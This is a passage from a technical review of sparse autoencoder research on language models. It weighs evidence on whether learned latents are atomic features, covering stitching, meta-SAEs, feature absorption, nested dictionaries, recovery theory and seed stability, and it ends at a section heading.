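To see what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE to another, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the dictionary size each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Across the GPT-2 SAEs, L0 ranged only from 35 to 44, but the mean squared error fell from 2.72 in the smallest to 1.14 in the largest.

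An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary probably covers that information already, and the combined dictionary counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity to those in the smaller dictionary, treating any latent above a threshold as a reconstruction latent.

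*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the method by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the two smallest dictionaries. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, 657 fell below the threshold of 0.7. When added one at a time to the smaller dictionary, 628 of these lowered its error and 29 raised it. The other 879 latents were classed as old information. Of these, 598 raised the error, but 281, nearly a third, lowered it. Bussmann and Leask call the choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary.

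Adding all 657 novel latents cut the error by almost 10%. Replacing the whole dictionary with the larger one cut it by 18%, so roughly half of the improvement came from new information. Leask and colleagues had to swap in the remaining latents. They linked every pair above the threshold and exchanged each connected group as a whole, which nearly always lowered L0. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. When the two dictionaries were the same size, 94% of latents had a match, so the differences between the small and large dictionaries were not mainly due to chance in training.

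The novel latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but not that every dictionary is. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture was about what happens as the dictionary grows without limit. The error was still falling at 98,304 latents, and Leask and colleagues did not study the much larger SAEs that Anthropic had trained by then. A greater problem for the idea that features are atomic is that some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. A "blue square" latent would do this too, because an even blend of "blue" and "square" is barely similar enough to each to count as a match.

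### Taking latents apart

If large dictionaries contain sums, a second SAE might recover the parts. Leask and colleagues trained such an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on decoder directions instead of activations. It had only 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four active for each direction. With so few meta-latents, it could not store each direction separately and had to find components that many directions share. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

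Besides Einstein, the meta-SAE decomposed a rugby latent into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R, and an Android latent into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To check such decompositions at scale, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, and "German" and "science" are enough to distinguish Einstein from four unrelated subjects. The test therefore shows that the components are relevant to the latent, but not that they are parts of it.

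*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post on the method by Bart, Michael and Patrick, connects decomposition with splitting. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents, one for the word "talk" had a single active component, for speaking. In the next larger dictionary it split into seven latents. All seven kept that component, and most added others, such as verbs used as nouns or phrases like "let's". This is what one would expect if narrow latents are broad ones plus something specific. However, this meta-SAE was trained on all eight dictionaries at once, so directions that recur across sizes carried more weight. That made it more likely to give "speaking" its own component.

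### Parts or neighbours?

Similar decompositions could appear even if the latents were atoms, as long as related atoms had similar directions. Suppose a model has seven atoms for the days of the week, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The average of the seven would have a cosine similarity of 0.76 with each. A single "weekday" meta-latent would account for 57% of each atom's squared length, about the share that the real meta-SAE explained. When discussing their stitching results, Bussmann and Leask described a weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary that seems to lie close to the average of the separate day latents in a much larger one.

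The directions of two latents aren't enough to tell whether one represents part of the other's concept or a separate, similar concept. Bart and colleagues list "physics" and Edison among the latents closest to Einstein in the same dictionary, with cosine similarities of 0.50 and 0.47. Physics is plausibly part of what the model represents about Einstein, whereas Edison is another inventor or scientist.

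The decomposition also leaves out much of the Einstein direction. Its six components have strengths between 0.19 and 0.31. If the components' directions are perpendicular and have length one, they account for just over a third of the Einstein direction's squared length. Bart and colleagues leave open whether the rest is unique to Einstein. They do not claim to have found the true atoms, and would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same size.

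One reader of the post objected that a small, lossy meta-SAE could be trained even on an ideal dictionary. Someone replied that ideal units would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. Much of the disagreement depends on this assumption. If atoms have unrelated directions, the meta-SAE is good evidence that many latents aren't atoms. But Bricken and colleagues expected the true features to come in tight clusters, in which case a meta-SAE would find shared components even among atoms.

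Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, and that replacing them with those latents makes the meta-SAE only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large dictionaries are composed of latents from smaller ones. But the smaller dictionary's latents may not be more basic. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges correlated features, and that the merging gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. A meta-latent that matches a latent from a small dictionary may therefore match a mixture of features.

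Interventions could provide better evidence, and Bart and colleagues tried a few. Replacing GPT-2's Tokyo latent with its Paris latent changed the preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. With meta-latents they could be more selective. Removing three of Tokyo's four components and adding one from Paris, for features of Romance-language words, made French and the euro the preferred answers but left the country as Japan and the continent as Asia. That is hard to explain if the city latents are indivisible. But they found this edit by trying every combination of components, and another combination, whose only added component was for the letters "-us", changed the country to France but left the continent as Asia.

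If composed latents are a fault of training, a different training objective might remove them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and penalised the SAE for directions that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. The gains were modest. The average correlation between the firing of two latents fell by 7.5%, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A latent for the word "too" split into its two senses, "excessively" and "also". The average score on an automated test of how well descriptions fit the latents rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale from −1 to 1. A stronger penalty made the latents fire together more often than before, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data. Levinson also allows that an Einstein latent may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

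### How "short" lost its first letter

A general latent can remain in a larger dictionary but become unreliable. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is always known. They used Gemma 2 2B with published SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each letter from the model's own activations.

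One latent at layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.81. But it did not fire on the word "short", and a second latent, which fired on variants of that word, fired instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

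Chanin and colleagues then set the "short" latent to zero, which hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When they removed the S direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The model was using the "starts with S" information, but the SAE had moved it into the latent for the single word "short", a process they call feature absorption.

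The saving is the same as with coloured shapes. Let $a_1$ be a general feature and $a_2$ a specific one, with perpendicular directions and strength one, and let $a_2$ occur only when $a_1$ does. By the parent-and-child identity from the theory of unique decompositions, the specific latent can take on a share $\delta$ of the general direction, becoming $a_2 + \delta a_1$, if the general latent's activation drops to $1 - \delta$ on inputs with both features. Chanin and colleagues show that the average penalty for the two latents is

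$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the general one occurs alone. More absorption always lowers the penalty, and the reconstruction stays exact. Their formula lets the specific latent's direction grow longer than one. With its length fixed at one, the cost on inputs with both features is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

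Absorption can happen even when a dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned a latent for the sum of the two and stopped using the general feature's latent on those inputs. Absorption also appeared, more weakly, when the general feature accompanied the specific one only 95% of the time.

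All the language-model SAEs tested showed absorption, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the method counts a case only if the main latents are all inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. Some splitting was harmless by comparison. In one SAE, the letter L had separate latents for upper and lower case, and a person could use both.

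Absorption is strong evidence that a simple-looking label is not enough reason to treat a latent as an atom. It is much weaker evidence that atoms don't exist, because the argument starts from a "starts with S" direction that the model really uses, for which the SAE failed to learn a reliable latent.

### Too few active latents

Sparsity can also mix features that don't form a hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created artificial data with five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE with the correct features but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the direction of the feature they tended to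 occur with. When the correlation was negative instead, they picked up a negative amount of that direction.

In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent. An L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many latents remained correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, but starting too low left many errors even after raising it to 11.

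An SAE with mixed latents can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features. They prove that when L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity, and here they would wrongly choose the mixed one.

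Nobody knows how many features are truly active at once in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the number from the average absolute cosine similarity between latents in the same dictionary, which rises when many latents mix in the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, since the curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some latents also seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The first-letter latents in *A is for Absorption* were cleanest at an L0 between 25 and 100, so the best setting probably varies between features and SAE designs.

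The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues decomposed had an L0 of about 40, so some of their composed latents may come from too much sparsity rather than from dictionary size. In a Top-k SAE, merging "blue" and "square" into one latent frees a slot among the k allowed to be active, but this helps only if k is too small. The GPT-2 SAEs instead had a penalty on activation values, which merging reduces at any sparsity setting. A "true" L0 exists only if there is a definite list of features to count. These experiments therefore show how an SAE can miss atoms that exist, but not that language models have any.

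### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tried to prevent splitting and absorption by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a single dictionary whose first part must also work as a smaller dictionary. Apart from a minor term that keeps latents from going unused, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

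where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. For Gemma 2 2B they used five sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the one for "short" comes later. The smallest dictionary must then reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" latent. If the two latents' directions are perpendicular and have length one, its squared error is 1 when the "starts with S" latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. Absorption therefore adds an error that the ordinary loss does not include. This discourages absorption only between latents that enter at different stages. If both enter at the same stage, every dictionary contains both or neither, and more than half of the 65,536 latents enter at the last stage.

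At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It needed one latent on average for each first letter instead of three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a latent for that name, whereas a Matryoshka SAE kept both latents. Nesting made reconstruction slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%, and increased training time by about 50%.

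The absorption and splitting figures all come from spelling tasks, so they may not hold for other subjects. They are also hard to compare across papers. *SAEBench* (2025), the set of shared tests that Bussmann and colleagues drew on, describes a version of the absorption measure based on how closely latents align with the probe, without testing the effect of removing them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits the Matryoshka design with much less absorption, splitting and composition, but concludes that it does not fully solve these problems.

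Evidence about composition is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour in the same dictionary. The average was considerably lower for Matryoshka SAEs. *Tree SAE* (2026), a later hierarchical design, uses the same measure. A high average could mean that latents share parts or that the model has many atoms with similar directions, an ambiguity that meta-SAEs also have.

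Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of larger SAEs are artefacts of the training objective rather than fundamental limits. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks atoms exist and SAEs have been missing them. But the nested loss also imposes an order from broad features to specific ones, whether or not the model has such an order. Its smallest dictionary is also a narrow SAE, and correlated features merge in narrow SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso have proposed a modified Matryoshka SAE to deal with this.

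## Do large enough dictionaries recover a stable set of atoms?

Peng and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE would keep broad latents without a nested loss if it were large enough and could use enough of its latents at once. They attribute composed latents to dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, and claim that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of atoms, starting with the most common. They call this the recovery principle, prove a version of it, and test three of its consequences.

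### The recovery principle

Suppose a model has $M$ atoms, with $K$ active on each input, and an SAE has room for only $m$ latents. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active. A dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms would miss, on an average input,

$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

active atoms. The theorem guarantees that the SAE recovers atom $i$ if

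$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof starts from the dictionary of the $m$ most common atoms, whose average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. An SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible must also have a small error. If atom $i$ is much more common than this error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most combinations that include it. Peng and colleagues show that accurately reconstructing one combination of $K$ atoms at all strengths requires a set of $K$ latents that span nearly the same space as the atoms. When combinations share only atom $i$, their sets of latents share only one latent, and its direction must be close to $a_i$.

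The first theorem requires that, for any two atoms, each occurs fairly often without the other. The paper's example is a person who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. Using one word for both would save effort until the person had to describe a tree on its own. A second theorem covers hierarchies in which a parent always occurs with one of two children. A child's direction is not unique in a hierarchy, so this theorem guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs.

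The guarantee covers few atoms. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, then $T(4096)$ is proportional to about $1/4096$, and the condition becomes $i \le 64/\sqrt{C}$. If we ignore the constant, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover the 64 most common atoms, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover about 362. If frequencies fall as $1/i^{1.2}$ instead, the guarantee for the smaller dictionary covers only about 4 atoms.

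The size of the constant $C$ also matters. With 32 atoms active at once, following the steps of the proof gives a $C$ above $10^{3000}$, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a realistic dictionary that leaves out any appreciable share of the atoms. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak, and their simulated SAEs recover far more atoms than it guarantees. The theorem gives a reason to expect the list of atoms to grow, but it does not predict how long the list will be.

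### Matches across sizes

Peng and colleagues tested the idea on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which a search engine can use to find texts with similar meanings. They trained Top-k SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million questions, answers and passages, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. They set $k$, the number of active latents for each vector, to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest.

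A direction counts as persistent if it has a match, at the usual threshold of 0.7, in every larger dictionary. At size 4,096, 2,974 Gemini directions and 2,841 Nemotron directions were persistent, or about 70% of each dictionary. Comparing latents by the inputs on which they fired, instead of by their directions, gave shares of 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

They also retrained some of the smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$, leaving the larger ones unchanged. The table gives the share of persistent directions before and after.

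| Dictionary size (original $k$) | Gemini, original $k$ | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron, original $k$ | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 (32) | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 (64) | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

The share of directions that are persistent falls at 32,768, even though a direction there needs matches in only two larger dictionaries to count as persistent, compared with five at 4,096. But the number of persistent directions rises, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as the recovery principle predicts.

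The results for $k = 128$ are harder to reconcile with the theory. The theorem assumes that an SAE of any size has as many active latents as there are active atoms. If 128 is closer to the true number, using it in the small dictionaries should have produced more matches, but it produced fewer in five of the six cases. This may be because a small dictionary lacks most of the atoms active on an input and uses the extra latents to approximate the missing ones. Peng and colleagues take the result to support the common practice of raising $k$ along with dictionary size.

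More common latents were also more likely to persist. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92% of the time. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

Larger dictionaries also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones while adding many narrow ones. In k-means clustering, by contrast, which puts each text in exactly one group, all the groups became smaller as their number grew. Some of this difference follows from the methods themselves, because an SAE can assign one text to both a broad latent and a narrow one. Still, the result is evidence that larger SAEs don't only split broad latents into narrower ones.

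For comparison, Peng and colleagues ran simulations with 4,096 known atoms, eight of them active at a time. With $k$ set correctly, 94 to 96% of latents were persistent when compared by when they fired, at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The embedding models therefore fit the theory less well than data designed to satisfy it. The frequencies of real atoms may fall more slowly than in the simulations, $k$ may be set incorrectly, or part of what the models represent may not consist of atoms.

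### Different training text

If the latents are atoms of the model, SAEs trained on different text should learn the same atoms where those atoms are common in both texts. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of text: the full set, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in another collection's dictionary. The range was almost the same, 25% to 57%, when they counted only pairs in which neither direction had another candidate match.

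The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched across collections, and the median was 1%. PCA is a weak baseline here because a small change in the data can rotate directions with similar variance into one another. Still, the comparison shows that similar text is not enough to make every method find matching directions across collections.

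Only two of the ten pairs of collections shared no datasets (Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia, and the two random groups), so the higher figures may partly reflect shared training text. But even the least similar pair shared 26% of its directions, and in the pairs with no shared datasets, latents that were common in both collections were much more likely to match. This is better evidence for atoms than persistence across dictionary sizes, because those dictionaries all learned from the same text and could all have learned the same accidental combinations.

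### Parents and children

The theory also predicts that a large enough dictionary contains both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them. Peng and colleagues checked this with three hierarchies: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that best identified it on half the examples, then tested that pair on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

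Given only the name of a city, no dictionary of any size had a latent that reliably detected its continent, so the researchers had to give the model the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. A model can therefore have a continent feature that isn't active every time one of that continent's cities comes up, which makes "Europe" and "Paris" a less strict hierarchy than they seem.

Words beginning with "a" show how a broad latent can disappear and return. In the Gemini dictionary of 512 latents, one latent fired on at least 88% of the test words in each of four groups: those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the best latent for "a" still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Other latents fired on most of the words in these three groups instead. At 131,072 latents, the "a" latent fired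 on at least 93% of the words in every group, and each two-letter prefix also had its own latent.

Peng and colleagues explain the sequence in terms of composed latents, or molecules. Using directions from the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, they found that the "ab" latent at size 2,048 was roughly

$$0.85\,a_{\text{ab}} + 0.36\,a_{\text{a}}.$$

The "ap" and "as" latents had the same form. The dictionary still contained the direction for "a", but spread over several latents, so no single latent fired on all the words. If we treat the largest dictionary's directions as atoms, we cannot find that they are composed, even if they are. Evidence that they are simpler has to come from elsewhere, such as the inputs they fire on.

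Their small example shows why the middle stage occurs. Suppose each input is a cat or a dog, and the model represents it as "pet" plus "cat" or "pet" plus "dog". The three directions are perpendicular and equally strong. With one latent, an SAE can do no better than "pet" plus half of "cat" and half of "dog", which leaves a squared error of 0.5. With two latents, it can learn "pet and cat" and "pet and dog" and reconstruct every input exactly with one active latent. With three latents, it can learn the atoms "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately.

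But a larger dictionary is not enough by itself to recover the atoms. In this example, the third latent doesn't improve reconstruction, because two latents already reconstruct the inputs perfectly, and separate atoms need two active latents per input instead of one. Separating "pet" and "cat" improves reconstruction only if their strengths vary independently, and the SAE can separate them only if $k$ allows both latents to be active on the same input.

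When Peng and colleagues set $k$ to 128 for every dictionary size they compared, the dip in recovery of the "a" feature disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. In the original series, $k$ rose from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew, so the "a" latent may have returned more because of the higher $k$ than because of the larger size.

### Were the GPT-2 dictionaries too sparse?

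This adds to the suspicion that the GPT-2 dictionaries behind the meta-SAE results were too sparse. Their L0 stayed between 35 and 44 as they grew. If more atoms than that are active at once, the recovery principle gives no reason to expect atoms even in the largest of these dictionaries, and we would expect to find latents like the one that combines Einstein with "scientist" and "German".

Peng and colleagues make a similar argument about the large SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers found that the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two places in San Francisco, have directions similar to that of the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. On the molecular account, these latents are similar because each contains the same atom for the area, and their directions should become less similar if the SAE can use more latents at once.

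Peng and colleagues found some evidence for this among the latents for words beginning with "a". The median cosine similarity between pairs of these latents was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. However, $k$ also doubled between the two dictionaries, and all these latents concern spelling. A more direct test, which they do not report, would be to train a meta-SAE on the largest dictionaries and see whether the latents still break into shared parts.

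The reply to the meta-SAE evidence also depends on knowing how many active latents are enough. If every composed latent can be explained by a $k$ that was too low, none can count against the theory. An independent estimate of $k$ would prevent this, but estimates are rough. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's figure of about 200 came from other models, and their method selects the $k$ that makes latents least similar to one another. A researcher who chooses $k$ that way cannot use low similarity as evidence that the latents are atoms.

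### Composed latents can persist

A latent can persist in larger dictionaries and still be a combination of atoms. At size 512, the broad "a" latent had a coefficient of 0.91 on the largest dictionary's "a" direction, with small contributions from "as", "ab" and other prefixes. At size 2,048, the "ab" latent had a coefficient of 0.85 on the largest dictionary's "ab" direction. If the largest dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular, as their median similarity of 0.008 suggests, these coefficients are close to cosine similarities. Both latents would then match an atom in that dictionary at a threshold of 0.7, although Peng and colleagues describe them as molecules.

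The stricter count, which requires that neither latent have another candidate, does not solve this problem, because the "ab" latent is an uneven blend with only one strong candidate. A higher threshold would remove more such cases. Peng and colleagues repeated the size comparison at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, but even 0.8 would accept the "ab" latent.

A latent can also count as persistent when no single direction persists across dictionaries, because its matches don't have to resemble each other. At a threshold of 0.7, an even blend of two perpendicular atoms could match the first atom in one larger dictionary and the second atom in another.

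*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an ICML 2026 abstract, adds a fourth prediction to the same theory, that different embedding models share features. It describes the stable features as ones "which we expect are the atomic features". That expectation is reasonable if the theory is true, but the matching experiments alone do not test whether the stable features are atomic.

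The experiments are also limited by their use of embedding models. They analyse the final vector for a whole text, whereas most of the SAEs in this debate analyse the residual stream. No later layer processes this vector, so researchers cannot change one of its features and see how the rest of the model's computation changes. Peng and colleagues suggest studying residual streams as a natural next step.

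### Atoms defined by geometry

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, also argue that language models have atoms, but they define them by the geometry of a single dictionary. A set of directions $D$ is an atom set for a collection of activations $m_i$ if

$$m_i = D\delta_i, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_0 \le K, \qquad |\langle d_i, d_j\rangle| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

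The conditions require that the atoms reconstruct every activation with at most $K$ active at once, and that they be nearly perpendicular to one another. The definition does not fix $K$ or $\epsilon$, so the coordinate axes of the activation space also qualify as atoms, with $K$ equal to the number of dimensions and $\epsilon$ equal to zero. The uniqueness theorem covers only the coefficients for a known dictionary, so it does not narrow the choice of dictionary either.

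"Perpendicular" has an unusual meaning here. Hu and colleagues point out that one can multiply a model's final activations by any invertible matrix and adjust the output weights to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but the angles between activations change, so ordinary angles may not mean much. They therefore replace the ordinary dot product with

$$\langle x, y \rangle = x^{\mathsf T}(DD^{\mathsf T})^{-1}y,$$

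which gives less weight to directions along which the atoms are concentrated. To estimate it without knowing the atoms, they use the average of $kk^{\mathsf T}$ over 100,000 activations $k$ in place of $DD^{\mathsf T}$. The two are sure to agree, up to scale, only if all atoms are equally strong on average and their strengths are uncorrelated. This fits poorly with a theory like that of Peng and colleagues, in which some atoms are far more common than others.

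To support the new product, Hu and colleagues measured the angles between activations for 128 names in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The angles clustered well away from 90 degrees with the ordinary dot product, but centred on 90 degrees in every model with the new one. However, the new product's rescaling would bring the average angle close to 90 degrees for almost any collection of high-dimensional vectors, whether or not they were made of atoms, so the result provides little evidence about atoms.

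They then score a dictionary in two ways. Faithfulness is $R^2$, the share of the activations' variance that it reconstructs. Stability, written $q^*$, applies the mutual coherence test for a unique sparse decomposition to quantiles of the overlap and of the number of active units, instead of their largest values:

$$q^* = \sup\left\{q : \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1}\right\}.$$

For example, if $q^*$ is 0.99, the test holds once we exclude the 1% of direction pairs that overlap most and the 1% of inputs with the most active units.

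On this scale, individual neurons had perfect faithfulness but a stability of 0.5%. Published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 averaged 48.8% for faithfulness and 68.2% for stability. Hu and colleagues trained their own SAEs, in which a latent fires only above a learned threshold, on nearly every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These SAEs averaged 99.90% for faithfulness and 99.85% for stability, and Hu and colleagues regard their latents as statistically close to ideal atoms.

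The stability score, $q^*$, does not measure whether another dictionary would contain the same directions. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* says that a good atom "should stay clear when the model sees different text", but $q^*$ is calculated without changing the text, size or training run. The score also does not provide the guarantee it is derived from, because that guarantee depends on the worst pair of latents. The Gemma 2 2B dictionaries apparently had 36,864 latents each, which makes about 679 million pairs. With a stability of 99.74%, nearly 1.8 million of those pairs could exceed the limit.

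The small training set is a more serious problem. Hu and colleagues used one activation per layer for each of about 20,000 names of people, places and things, so the Gemma 2 2B dictionary had almost two latents for every activation. A dictionary that large could reconstruct the data well by memorising much of it, and Hu and colleagues describe no test on names left out of training. They found that faithfulness was high only when the number of latents exceeded a threshold that rose with the amount of data. They infer that more data contains more atoms, but memorisation would produce the same pattern.

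However, the latents do not look like pure memorisation. At layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the latents that fired on "Beijing" responded to eight Chinese cities, and another to 22 cities, most of them capitals. But a third fired on Beijing alone, and a fourth on Beijing and Cadbury. In a run on names from Wikidata, about eight latents were active per name. At that rate, 36,864 latents trained on 20,000 names would each fire on only four or five names on average, which leaves little evidence of what a latent represents.

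Hu and colleagues also prove that SAEs with thresholds can identify atoms, assuming that the atoms exist and barely overlap. If the SAE's weights match the atoms, a suitable threshold separates active atoms from inactive ones. The proof doesn't show that training would find those weights or that no other dictionary would do as well.

Four of the same researchers extended the work in November 2026. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used text from Wikipedia and entries from Wikidata. In language models, SAEs of the earlier type had an average faithfulness of 90 to 95%, and a new version reached 95 to 97%. The models and training setups differ, but the drop from 99.9% suggests that the earlier figure depended on the original conditions. The researchers also compared the atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using a fixed list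 of basic meanings. A few atoms corresponded to a basic meaning, but more often several atoms from different layers together represented one.

In the new version, latents can have negative as well as positive activations, whereas Peng and colleagues require the strengths of atoms to be non-negative. The example of three directions in a plane showed that this choice can change which decomposition is sparsest. The same model could therefore have different atoms under the two theories, and neither group has compared its atoms with the other's.

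## Do repeated training runs find the same features?

An SAE's initial weights are random and its loss has many local minima, so the latents it learns may depend on the random seed. If the latents are units of the model, the seed should make little difference. Researchers test this by training several SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, and counting how many latents from one run have a match in another.

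Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two Top-k SAEs in this way on Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of one MLP over 8 billion tokens. They then paired the latents one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents met this standard. An earlier post by their research group, EleutherAI, gave 53% for what appears to be the same experiment.

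Seven more runs matched some of the remaining latents, but on average about 35% of a run's latents still had no partner in any of the other eight. The overlap was even smaller for Llama 3 8B, where two dictionaries of 131,072 latents shared 30%. On Pythia, overlap fell as the dictionary or $k$ grew, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

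Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it accurately predicted when it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that another run finds.

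Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They averaged the similarity of all matched pairs instead of counting the pairs above a threshold, and got 0.80 for Top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia's residual stream. This conflicts less with the 42% figure than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches, and about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Similarity rose with how often latents fired, from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common, which fits Peng and colleagues' prediction that SAEs recover common atoms first.

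### Ninety-six runs on one layer

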